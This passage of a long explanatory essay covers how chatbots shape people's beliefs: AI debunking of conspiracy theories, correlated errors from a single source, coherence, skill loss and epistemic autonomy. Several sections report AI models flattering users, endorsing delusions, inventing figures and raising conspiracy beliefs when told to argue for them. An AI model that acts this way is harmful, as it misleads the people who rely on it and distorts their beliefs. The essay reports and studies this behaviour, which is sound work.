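Some people have reportedly developed bizarre beliefs during long exchanges with chatbots, which the press has called "AI psychosis". *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) mentions an app developer who came to believe they were living in an AI simulation. Batista and Griffiths's model shows how repeated confirmation could entrench such a belief, but their experiment, which used a number game, raised people's confidence by only a few points.

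The reports can't show whether a chatbot caused a delusion, worsened one that had already begun, or had no effect on it. Finding out would require comparing these people with others who were equally vulnerable but used chatbots less. The reports are a poor basis for estimating how often chatbots cause delusions, but they do give developers a good reason to train models not to endorse them.

### Correcting a false belief

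AI can also persuade people that they are wrong, even about beliefs that many psychologists thought evidence couldn't change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to answer the reasons each person gave. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

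In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset and that the analysis hadn't screened participants as the article described. The result still seems to hold. The data archive that Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected in September covers 2,044 believers and still shows a reduction of about 20%. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the finding in two independent experiments.

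Costello, Pennycook and Rand have since tried to find out why it works. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they ran two experiments with 2,193 US adults, whose belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice averaged about 81 out of 100 at the start. Talking to GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points in the first experiment, and talking to GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.6 in the second. Talking to an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by 1.4 points. These are large effects for a single conversation, but most people still held their belief, only less strongly. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after talking to GPT-5.2.

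The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell by similar amounts when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or told the AI to inform rather than persuade. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. But when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The experiments could have missed small differences, since comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points.

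The AI without evidence still told people that their theory was false, so its assertion alone seems to account for little of the effect. Trust in AI mattered somewhat, but the conversations also worked on people who trusted it less than average. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* tested whether the perceived source mattered in an experiment with 955 people. The effect held whether people thought the messages came from a human or an AI, according to ScienceUpFirst's summary, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

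The source matters as well as the evidence. Participants followed the AI's arguments, but they mostly had only its word for the facts in them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows how much those facts matter. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for it. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger, perhaps because more of the information in them was new.

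A further conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it raised belief by just 4.6 points when arguing for the theory, but still lowered it by 11 when arguing against. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did as instructed. People's responsiveness to evidence therefore helps them only if something ensures that the AI's claims are accurate.

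Corrections have less effect when little evidence exists. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested AI corrections within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. In both cases, belief fell by about 7 points compared with people who discussed an unrelated topic. The reduction was still about 6 points larger than from giving people a fixed list of facts.

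The evidence on how long corrections last is mixed. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from the ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports a lasting reduction. After the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the AI were also less suspicious about a second assassination attempt two months later. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a church shooting, measured a month later. The Trump and Kirk follow-ups concerned new events, so they provide little evidence on whether the original beliefs returned.

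Researchers in these experiments usually instructed the AI to argue against the person's belief. A voter who asks "Am I right?" gives no such instruction, which helps explain how a model can correct people in an experiment but agree with them too readily elsewhere.

### What makes a confirmation worth having

The chatbot's agreement is more informative if the voter asks in a way that makes it less likely to agree when she is wrong. If she cut that chance from 90% to 30%, and the chatbot still agreed with true views 95% of the time, its agreement would raise her confidence from 60% to about 83%.

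She could start a new conversation with memory switched off and ask "What would this measure do to home building?" without giving her opinion. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and more so when users wrote in the first person. She can also run the two-conversation test on her own opinion, saying in one that the cap will reduce building and in the other that it won't. If the chatbot agrees both times, its agreement is weak evidence for either claim.

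It is also useful for her to ask for the strongest objection to her view, but a chatbot can argue any side, so she needs to check whether the objection holds up. If the chatbot objects that this cap exempts new buildings, she can look for the exemption in the text of the measure. If it is there, she has a reason to be less confident that the cap will put builders off. If the best objections she gets are false or trivial, she has a better reason to keep her view than the chatbot's agreement.

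A second chatbot is a poor check if she first tells it what she thinks, because it may agree for the same reason the first one did. A forecast of home building that the council published before the campaign would be a better check because nobody wrote it to agree with her, though it may be biased in other ways.

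## Relying on an AI for most of what one believes

In the year after the ballot, the voter asks the same chatbot all her civic questions, including ones about a school merger, the council's debt, the new bus lanes and the safety of the tap water. She could be right about how far to trust each answer and still underestimate the risk of being wrong about nearly everything, because her beliefs influence one another and now also share a source.

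### How one belief changes others

In *A Network Approach to Investigate the Dynamics of Individual and Collective Beliefs*, Vlasceanu, Dyckovsky and Coman (2024) describe a person's beliefs as part of a network that also contains evidence and perceived norms, meaning what she thinks other people do or expect. They call the model BENDING (Beliefs, Evidence, Norms, Dynamic Information Networked Graphs). When one item in the network changes, the items tied to it also change, and those with stronger ties change more. A central belief has many ties, so a change to it can shift much of the network.

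One of the voter's central beliefs is that the council is honest about money. If the chatbot persuades her that the council hides its debts, she may also start to doubt its figures on the school merger and its reasons for the bus lanes. Her belief that the library opens at nine has little connection to her other beliefs, so an error in it would not spread to them.

Guingrich and colleagues use the model to describe what can happen after a person offloads a belief to an AI. Once established, the belief may lead to new beliefs and change how strongly older ones are connected, a process they call a cascade. They call offloading local if its effects stay within one belief or decision, and network-level if they spread. Offloading is basic when the person takes a belief directly from the AI, and non-basic when she reaches it through something she offloaded earlier. In their example, someone first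 adopts an AI's view of which news sources are reliable, then believes what those sources report without evaluating it.

Suppose the voter's chatbot recommends one of her city's two newspapers, and she reads it every morning for a year. She picks up hundreds of beliefs from it without asking the chatbot about any of them. If she then learns that the chatbot based its recommendation on a ten-year-old ranking, that undermines her original reason to trust the paper, and she probably can't remember which of her beliefs came from the paper. But if she has seen its reports confirmed many times during the year, her trust no longer rests on the chatbot's advice.

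Guingrich and colleagues say that network-level effects can also arise through repeated consultation. This differs from a cascade, in which an error spreads from one belief to the next. With repeated consultation, twenty answers can all be wrong because the same fault produced them, even if none influenced another. BENDING describes cascades well, but its ties represent how beliefs influence each other, not how likely they are to be false together.

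The evidence for cascades from AI is indirect. *Networks of Beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2025) reports support for a comparable network theory from two surveys, of 973 and 669 people. This makes it plausible that a belief from a chatbot would spread as other beliefs do, but Guingrich and colleagues propose the idea as a framework for research and report no measurements of it.

### Twenty beliefs with a common fault

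If the voter holds twenty beliefs, each with a 10% chance of being false, then on average two are false. The chance that many are false at once depends on whether the errors are independent.

If the errors are independent, the chance that more than half of the twenty beliefs are false is about 0.7 in a million. Now suppose that all twenty came from one source, which has a 10% chance of a fault that makes them all false, and that otherwise they are all true. Each belief still has a 10% chance of being false, and the average number of false beliefs is still two, but one person in ten is now wrong about all twenty.

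| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false beliefs | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that all twenty are true | 12% | 90% |
| Chance that more than half are false | Less than 1 in a million | 10% |

The shared source is better in one respect, because it gives her a 90% chance of being right about everything, compared with 12% if the errors are independent. If the beliefs were about twenty unrelated bus times, she would have little reason to prefer either arrangement.

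The difference matters more when beliefs have to correct each other. If the errors are independent, she typically has eighteen true beliefs that might expose the two false ones. For example, if she wrongly believes that the council has no debt, a true belief about its interest payments should make her suspicious. When the shared fault occurs, all twenty beliefs are false, so she has no true ones among them to expose the errors.

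Real faults are rarely so complete. A slant towards landlords could affect a chatbot's answers about housing but not its answers about tap water. Suppose instead that the fault occurs 10% of the time, and that each belief has a 55% chance of being false when it occurs and a 5% chance when it doesn't. Each belief still has a 10% chance of being false overall (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05). The chance that more than half are false is about 6%, which is lower than before but still tens of thousands of times higher than if the errors were independent.

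### Why fitting together proves little

The voter may feel reassured because her beliefs seem to support one another. The chatbot told her that the council is short of money, that it is merging schools to save on buildings, and that it has put off repairing the roads.

Agreement can be excellent evidence. Suppose a fire started in one of 100 houses, each equally likely, and two witnesses independently name a house. Each witness is right 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 houses at random. If both name the same house, the probability that they are right is about 95%, because they would both name the right house 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) but agree on a wrong one only about 0.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 99). If the second witness is instead repeating what the first told her, the probability is still 30%.

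The philosopher C. I. Lewis used agreeing witnesses to explain how beliefs can support one another. Coherentists go further and hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together (Olsson 2025, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An obvious objection is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with the world. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. For the voter, these would include beliefs about what she has seen herself, such as the potholes on her street.

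Lewis thought that agreement among reports could make a claim highly probable only if each report had some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that the reports only had to be independent. In the usual probabilistic treatment, Lewis was right. If a witness is just as likely to make a claim when it is false as when it is true, her report leaves the odds of the claim unchanged, and so does agreement from any number of independent witnesses like her. Michael Huemer, who gave an early version of this proof, later questioned whether it defines independence correctly, and BonJour moved away from his original position.

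A chatbot's answers usually have some credibility, so they meet Lewis's condition. But they fail the condition he and BonJour agreed on, that reports be independent, because twenty answers from one model are more like one witness speaking twenty times than twenty witnesses.

Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that a set of twenty true beliefs always fits together. With independent errors, a set containing at least one false belief might fit together only 10% of the time, because an error tends to conflict with another belief. Finding that the set fits would then raise the probability that all twenty are true from 12% to 58%. With one shared fault, the false beliefs might fit together 90% of the time, because they all err in the same direction, and finding a fit would raise the probability only from 90% to 91%. She would be more likely to be right about everything in the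 second case, but almost none of that confidence would come from the fit.

Coherence is an imperfect guide to truth even when the sources are independent and credible. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of beliefs is more likely to be true, even when everything else is equal. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is usually more likely to be true. When beliefs clash, that is often a good reason to reconsider at least one of them. The voter should therefore take contradictions between the chatbot's answers seriously, but should not be much reassured if there are none.

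### Many true beliefs and an understanding of the subject

Even if all twenty beliefs are true, she may not see how they are related. *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) discusses a view on which understanding consists of grasping how pieces of information relate to one another. Twenty beliefs form 190 pairs, and asking about each belief separately does not lead her to consider, for example, how the council's debt bears on the school merger.

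A person who has only memorised an AI's answers about a council's finances would notice what she lacks when something changed. If interest rates fell, someone who understood the finances could work out that the council's debt would become cheaper and that the case for merging the schools might therefore weaken, while she would have to ask the AI again. BonJour's account of coherence includes this difference, because on his account a system of beliefs is less coherent when it splits into parts with few inferential connections between them.

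Philosophers disagree about whether understanding a subject has a special value that knowledge lacks. *Social Epistemology and the Acquisition of Understanding* notes that many now think it does, yet debates about testimony still focus almost entirely on knowledge and justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out that others deny it has any special value. Whichever side is right, understanding has a practical benefit for the voter, since someone who knows how debts, interest and budgets are connected has more ways to notice a false answer about any of them.

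A chatbot can help with this if she asks it to. She can type "How does the debt affect the school merger?" as easily as "How large is the debt?", then follow the explanation and ask about any step that seems doubtful. However, if the facts and the links between them both come from a faulty source, she could end up with a well-organised but mistaken picture of the council's finances, much as conspiracy theorists often have a mistaken explanation for everything.

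### Hila's argument about reliable answers

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that making AI more reliable brings a problem of its own.

Hila distinguishes two ways for a belief to be justified. A belief has reliabilist justification if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows why. It has reflective justification if the believer has access to the reasons for it and understands them. A commuter who crosses a bridge relies on engineering standards she has never examined, while an engineer can explain those standards and revise them when new evidence comes in.

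The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has time to justify most of their beliefs reflectively, so people divide the work. Each person reasons carefully in her own field and checks that her sources in other fields are trustworthy.
2. Shared knowledge stays justified, and improves, only if enough people do their part.
3. A language model reliably passes on what people have already justified, but has no reflective justification of its own.
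4. The better the model's answers are, the less incentive people have to reason through a task themselves.
5. If enough people stop reasoning in their own fields, shared knowledge becomes less justified, and the models have less good material to learn from.

The third premise is out of date. AI systems have since produced mathematical proofs that no person had found, and people and proof-checking programs can verify them. Whether or not these systems have reflective access to their reasons, they do more than pass on what people had already established. This weakens the last part of the conclusion, because models may depend less on a fresh supply of human reasoning than Hila expected. The loss of human reasoning is still a problem. Hila similarly argues that attempts to explain how AI models reach their outputs could succeed completely and still leave people with less reason to think.

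The fourth premise is plausible for any one task, since people tend to take the easiest route to an answer. But someone who saves an hour on one question can use it to think about another. Hila's first premise implies that a structural engineer who asks a chatbot about bus lanes has given up nothing her community was counting on. The danger comes when she also stops working through the loads on her bridges. Hila cites no measurements of how often people stop thinking through questions in their own field.

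The second premise leaves open how many people are enough. A city may need only a few people who understand its water supply, provided that others can identify them and would notice if they became careless. But those few have to be trained, and students who never practise the reasoning won't become experts who could check the models.

Some philosophers would also reject Hila's claim that only reflective justification produces knowledge. On a purely reliabilist view, the voter may know as much as the engineer about whether the bridge is safe. But a reliabilist should still want some people to understand the reasons for a belief, because otherwise nobody could tell when its source had stopped being reliable.

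Hila also concedes that the decline might correct itself, because people would have a new incentive to reason for themselves if the pool of reliable knowledge stagnated. Hila expects language models to improve understanding and curiosity when people put learning ahead of quick results. To encourage such use, Hila proposes guidelines for individuals, norms for institutions and perhaps legal limits.

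In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) warn of what they call "epistemia", a condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluating evidence. They argue that a user who receives a finished answer with no sign of uncertainty or conflict stops asking what the evidence supports and asks what sounds right. They attribute this to how language models are built, not just to misuse. Their description fits people who accept confident answers without checking, but product design also matters. A chatbot that links to its evidence and declines questions it can't answer gives users something besides the wording to judge by.

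### Evidence on the loss of skills

Researchers have begun to measure what people can still do when they no longer have the AI. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. People learn skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, through practice. Basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, are general capacities that many skills rely on.

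The best-known evidence on skills comes from a 2025 study of endoscopists, the doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues compared how often these doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, before and after their clinics introduced an AI that helps detect them. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the AI, a relative fall of about a fifth.

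Cash and colleagues are right to conclude only that the AI "may have led to skill decay". The study used past records from two periods, and something else, such as the mix of patients, could have changed between them. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may have become less vigilant because they were used to having help, in which case a few weeks without it might restore their performance. For the patients examined during those months, it made no difference which explanation was right. The figures also don't show how well the doctors did with the AI, so we can't judge from them whether introducing it was a mistake.

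It is easier to see how AI could prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), high school students practised a new mathematical concept. One group had an AI that would solve the practice problems for them. They did better than students without AI during practice, but worse on a later test that everyone took without it. Another group used an AI tutor that probed what they knew and helped them fill the gaps without giving away the answers. These students did no worse on the test than those who had practised without AI, although the result doesn't show that the tutor taught them more.

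Cash and colleagues think basic abilities are less at risk. Their main argument is that, in decades of research on cognitive training, people have improved at the task they practised but gained little in general ability. If practice barely improves basic abilities, a lack of practice may not harm them much either. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because an ability that is hard to improve could still decline from disuse. Cash and colleagues also note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and leave open what effects decades of reliance on AI, or reliance that begins in early childhood, might have.

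Someone who asks an AI about everything most needs the skills for judging claims, such as comparing sources and noticing implausible figures. People acquire these skills through practice, so on this account they are among the abilities at risk. None of the studies above measured them over a long period. If these skills declined, the voter would become worse at catching the chatbot's errors as more of her beliefs came to depend on it.

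### When many people ask the same few models

A fault in a popular model may affect millions of people. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users rely on a handful of chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so a single update could shift what many people believe in the same direction. They call this possible result an algorithmic monoculture. People who don't use chatbots can be part of it too, because they talk to people who do and read text that AI has written. Marchal and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that AI had produced all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles.

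When people all rely on the same AI, each of them can become more accurate while their majority vote becomes less accurate. Suppose 101 residents vote on a factual question, such as whether the council's debt has grown, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they instead all adopt the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time, the majority will be right only 90% of the time, because their errors no longer cancel out.

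Some evidence suggests that AI makes what people say more alike. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025) in which people learned about a topic from either a Google search or an AI, then wrote advice for a friend without any help. Those who had used the AI wrote shorter, less distinctive advice that raters found less helpful. They had also spent less time learning and felt less ownership of what they had learned. A likely reason is that people who search have to choose which pages to open and put the information together themselves, whereas the AI had already done both. The experiment measured advice written soon after learning, so it does not show that a society's beliefs are converging.

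We would also expect people's beliefs to converge if they were learning the truth, as astronomers' beliefs did when they came to agree that the Earth goes round the Sun. In the 2026 study of sycophancy and decisions discussed earlier, a model's advice made people's choices more alike and, where there was a right answer, more accurate. The worry is about agreement that comes from a shared source and would have been just as strong if the source had been wrong.

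Guingrich and colleagues also expect chatbots that remember their users to reinforce each user's existing beliefs, which would drive people apart. This seems to conflict with the previous prediction, but both could happen at once. The same model might encourage two neighbours in opposite views on the rent cap while giving both the same short list of considerations, so that they disagree more firmly about a narrower question. A survey of only how they would vote would show the growing disagreement but not the growing similarity in how they think about the cap.

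### Compared with what people did before

Before she used a chatbot, the voter read one newspaper, talked to colleagues who read it too and picked up much of her politics from her family, so she never had twenty independent sources. *Collective minds*, a review of research on social networks, describes experiments by Vlasceanu and Coman in which people's beliefs grew more alike through conversation, even among group members who never spoke to each other. How alike two people's beliefs became depended on how many steps apart they were in the network. Whole villages and professions have shared errors for generations without computers. The 98% in the voting example therefore applies to an ideal case that few real communities come near.

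A chatbot should be compared with the sources it replaces. If a person's old sources gave them false beliefs 20% of the time and tended to be wrong about the same things, a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would halve their errors without adding a new kind of risk. If the chatbot also corrects a mistaken central belief, such as that official statistics are all made up, they may go on to correct many others without its help.

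An AI can also look for contradictions that people rarely check for, since few people would compare all 190 pairs in a set of twenty beliefs. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an AI could point out when new information conflicts with a person's existing beliefs, explain the conflict and help her update. They also imagine AI systems checking an expert's advice for conflicts of interest, or acting as devil's advocate in a group whose members agree too readily. But finding a contradiction doesn't show which belief is false. If the voter lets the chatbot decide that too, she may reject something she saw herself and accept one of the chatbot's errors instead.

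One advantage of shared errors is that they are easier to detect. If one fault makes all twenty beliefs false, she can detect it by checking any one of them, whereas if errors are independent, she learns only about the belief she checks. In the less extreme example, where the fault makes 55% of the beliefs false, finding one false belief raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 55%. If she checks three and finds them all true, the probability falls to about 1%.

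The checks have to use a source other than the chatbot and cover questions that the fault would affect. Twenty correct opening times wouldn't reveal a slant on housing. She would do better to pick a few beliefs that many others depend on, such as the size of the council's debt, and check them against the published accounts. She should probably start with what the chatbot told her about the local newspapers, since she has been reading one of them every morning for a year.

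## Whether a belief taken from an AI is still one's own

Suppose everything the voter has learned from the chatbot in a year is true, and she has good grounds for trusting it. A friend might still complain that these beliefs aren't her own, because she only took them from the chatbot. The friend is appealing to epistemic autonomy, and philosophers disagree about what that requires.

### Five accounts of autonomy

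On the most demanding account, an autonomous person relies only on herself. Elizabeth Fricker, quoted in Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, describes such a person as someone who "takes no one else's word for anything". She thinks anyone who tried to live that way would be paranoid, badly lacking in ability or incoherent. Hardwig also rejected the ideal, and almost nobody now defends it in full.

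Weaker versions have more support. Joseph Shieber would apply Kant's advice to think for oneself only in philosophy, morality and mathematics. Finnur Dellsén argues that people should think for themselves for the sake of others, because a consensus is more reliable when its members reached it independently. Dellsén's argument gives a city a good reason to want some voters who don't defer, but it doesn't make a deferring voter's belief any less her own.

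Thomas Scanlon argues that an autonomous person can rely on someone else's judgement if she can give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and weighs it against contrary evidence. A voter who has checked fifty of the chatbot's dates can do both. A user who follows Lange's rule for deferring can too, since she goes back to the AI with any reasons it may have missed.

Scanlon's condition fits a broader view that people govern their beliefs by responding to reasons. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey uses this view to explain what is wrong with the methods police use to extract false confessions. Keeping a suspect awake bypasses his ability to respond to reasons, lying to him about the evidence exploits it, and threatening him with execution subverts it by leaving him no real alternative. Lying is the closest of these to a chatbot's use of invented figures to support a claim,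 although the chatbot may not intend to deceive.

Simion, in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, objects that Lackey's view excuses too many people. George, a sexist, believes a known liar and ignores a woman who is an expert on the subject. His belief doesn't respond to the evidence, so on that view it isn't an exercise of his agency, yet the failure is plainly his own. Simion proposes that something a person does is an exercise of her epistemic agency if epistemic norms govern it and she has an unobstructed capacity to respond to the reasons those norms generate, even if she responds badly. On this minimal view, a voter who believes a chatbot without thinking still holds the belief as her own, though she has exercised her agency badly.

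Oddly, Simion concludes that George's prejudice does obstruct his capacity, so his belief isn't an exercise of it. George is still to blame because he acquired the prejudice through his own agency. The minimal view therefore differs less from Lackey's over George than the objection implies. The two views differ more over liars and careless believers, whose capacity is unobstructed.

Zagzebski, who defends preemption, argues that deferring can itself express autonomy. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) summarises her argument, which starts from a reflective person who wants her beliefs to be true and to fit together. She can't test her own faculties without using them, so she has to trust them. To be consistent, she must also trust other people who use similar faculties with similar care. If she conscientiously judges that someone is more likely than she is to reach the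 truth, she governs herself well by believing what that person believes. Zagzebski thinks that even a GPS can have this kind of authority, though without the trust that exists between people.

One of her conditions, which Jäger quotes, is that the reason for adopting an authority's belief doesn't depend on what the belief is. If the chatbot had given a different date for the rent cap, the voter would have had the same reason to believe it. This seems right for dates but is more troubling for fairness, because the voter would be equally ready to adopt either of two opposite values.

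Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, describe autonomy as having four features, each a matter of degree: figuring things out for oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own competences, and believing conscientiously. In their example, a nine-year-old who uses Grammarly, a program that corrects writing, has minimal autonomy, while a professional editor who uses it remains highly autonomous. They also warn of "autonomy self-deception", in which someone keeps up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent.

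A graded account suits AI better than a yes-or-no test, because the same answer can reach a beginner and an expert, who may own the resulting belief to different degrees. But the account still needs a way to combine the features. For example, the voter who tested the chatbot on fifty dates has excellent reasons to trust it on the fifty-first, but hasn't worked out anything about that date herself.

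In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (October 2026), Carter and Levy argue that any autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools. If they are right, the friend's complaint has to be about how the voter manages her dependence, because depending on an AI doesn't by itself show that her belief isn't her own.

### Being able to change one's mind

Part of managing a belief is being able to drop it. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) discusses Claire, who grew up among racists, came to believe that white people are superior, and later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. The paper describes three ways AI could make it harder for her to change her mind. Propagandists can use it to profile her and target her with racist material. Search engines and social media can keep her in a bubble where she hears only people who agree with her. AI can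 also make statistics so easy to find that they become the default kind of knowledge. She may then take a correlation between skin colour and success as support for her belief, even though it doesn't show that one causes the other.

Claire can still change her mind, but all this makes doing so harder than keeping the belief. The belief is also part of the story she tells about herself, but she wants to become someone who doesn't hold it.

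Coeckelbergh's example is a thought experiment about social media and search, and it includes no measurements. AI can also have the opposite effect. Conversations with it have weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, so a chatbot could plausibly help Claire. The example is most useful for showing that whether a belief is one's own depends on what happens to it later as well as where it came from. A voter who takes her view of rent caps from a chatbot, but would give it up if the evidence changed, has more control over it than a voter who reasoned her way to a view at twenty and hasn't considered anyone else's since.

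### The ownership argument

The friend's complaint can be put as an argument:

1. A belief is a person's own only if she holds it for reasons she recognises.
2. When she has offloaded a belief to an AI, the reasons for it lie in the AI.
3. So an offloaded belief is not her own.

An ordinary visit to the doctor shows a problem with premise 2. A cardiologist tells a patient that his irregular heartbeat is harmless. The reasons are in the heart trace, which only the cardiologist can read. But the patient has his own reasons to believe this: the cardiologist is qualified, was right about an earlier illness and gains nothing by reassuring him. He recognises these reasons and could state them. Premise 2 is therefore true only of reasons about the heart, while premise 1 allows reasons of any kind, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

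A defender could close the gap by changing premise 1 to say that a belief is a person's own only if she holds it for reasons about the matter itself. The voter who found 48 of the chatbot's 50 dates correct, and so believes the next date it gives, for the start of the rent cap, has good reasons to trust the chatbot but none about the rent cap itself. The revised premise implies that her belief isn't hers. But it also implies that her belief about her own date of birth isn't hers, since she has only her parents' word and a certificate for it, and this is too implausible to accept.

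Matheson and Lougheed mention a baseball fan who stands on a friend's shoulders to see whether a runner has stolen second base. The fan relies on the friend without losing any autonomy, which seems to help the voter. But the fan does the looking himself, so he is more like the student who followed the chatbot's proof about prime numbers than the roommate who read only the answer. The comparison therefore doesn't settle the harder case.

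Premise 1 is too strict even in its original form. People forget why they believe things. Most adults who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia couldn't say how they found out. A gambler who is sure his luck is about to turn may be unable to name a reason, but nobody would say the belief is someone else's.

The argument is strongest against a user who has no reasons bearing on the matter and no reason to trust the AI. Even then, it shows that her belief is poorly supported, not that it isn't hers. Philosophers who want a clear case of a belief that isn't the believer's own tend to imagine a more drastic influence than a chatbot, which doesn't compel anyone to believe what it says. Tweedt's review of *Autonomous knowledge* describes J. Adam Carter's view that a person doesn't know something if an external device compelled her to believe it.

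The friend is partly right. If the voter has no reasons about the matter itself, she can't work out for herself when the belief needs to change. Neither can someone who has only memorised an AI's answers about the council's finances.

### A date, a diagnosis, a moral verdict and a frame

The accounts of autonomy give different results when applied to these four cases:

- The voter believes the chatbot's date for the rent cap, having found it reliable on similar dates.
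- A doctor gives up her own diagnosis for that of a well-tested AI system, without knowing how the system reached it.
- The voter believes that the cap is unfair because the chatbot said so, and hasn't thought about why.
- The voter decides against the cap by weighing five true points that the chatbot selected, and doesn't notice that it left out the schoolchildren.

| Is the belief her own? | Date | Diagnosis | Moral verdict | Unnoticed frame |
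|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | No | No | No | Depends on the version |
| Scanlon's condition | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Zagzebski | Yes | Yes | Only if she has good grounds for deferring | Doubtful |
| Bracker and van Woudenberg | Partly | Largely | Slightly | Features conflict |
| Simion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The self-reliance account differs from all the others on the date and the diagnosis. On the graded account, the doctor's belief is more her own than the voter's is because, like the professional editor, she is competent enough to notice some bad suggestions. How much this helps depends on the system. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) points out that a radiologist learns to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan, whereas AI systems often fail without any warning sign. An expert who can't tell when to be suspicious has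 lost some control over her judgement, however much she knows.

The disagreement over the moral verdict is about deferring on values. The University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* project holds that deferring about facts seems much less problematic than deferring about values. It contrasts believing that vaccines are safe because an expert said so with believing, for the same sort of reason, that the community matters more than the individual. Zagzebski thinks people may take moral beliefs on authority but can't get moral understanding that way. But to take the chatbot's verdict on authority, the voter would have to judge conscientiously that it is more likely than she is to be right about fairness, and she couldn't learn that from any track record.

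The unnoticed frame looks the most like thinking for oneself. The voter weighed every point, and if she also checked each one, she meets a standard of self-reliance that covers only beliefs. But she fails a standard that also covers the choice of what to look into. She also fails Scanlon's condition, because she can't give reasons for trusting a selection she doesn't know anyone made. On Simion's view, people who reason from misleading evidence still exercise their agency, so the voter probably does too.

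An AI's wording can have a similar effect. *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026), a conference paper, describes the risk that someone struggling to express a thought accepts an AI's phrasing too early as what she meant. A belief she acquired this way would probably feel more like her own than a date she looked up. The feeling of ownership is therefore a poor guide to whether a belief is one's own, as it was for the people who wrote with slanted writing assistants and denied any influence.

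### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of how people hand their judgement to an AI. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 60% used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Two of the four researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

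Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are out of line with them. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her beliefs by leading her to think that the forest is scrubland. It might distort her value judgement by pressuring her, without her noticing, into ranking the economy above the environment. Or it might distort her action by drafting a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

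One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It also rated four amplifying factors, which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. The rates of "severe" ratings below are the rounded figures Anthropic published with the study.

| What the model rated | What counts as severe | Severe rate |
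|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
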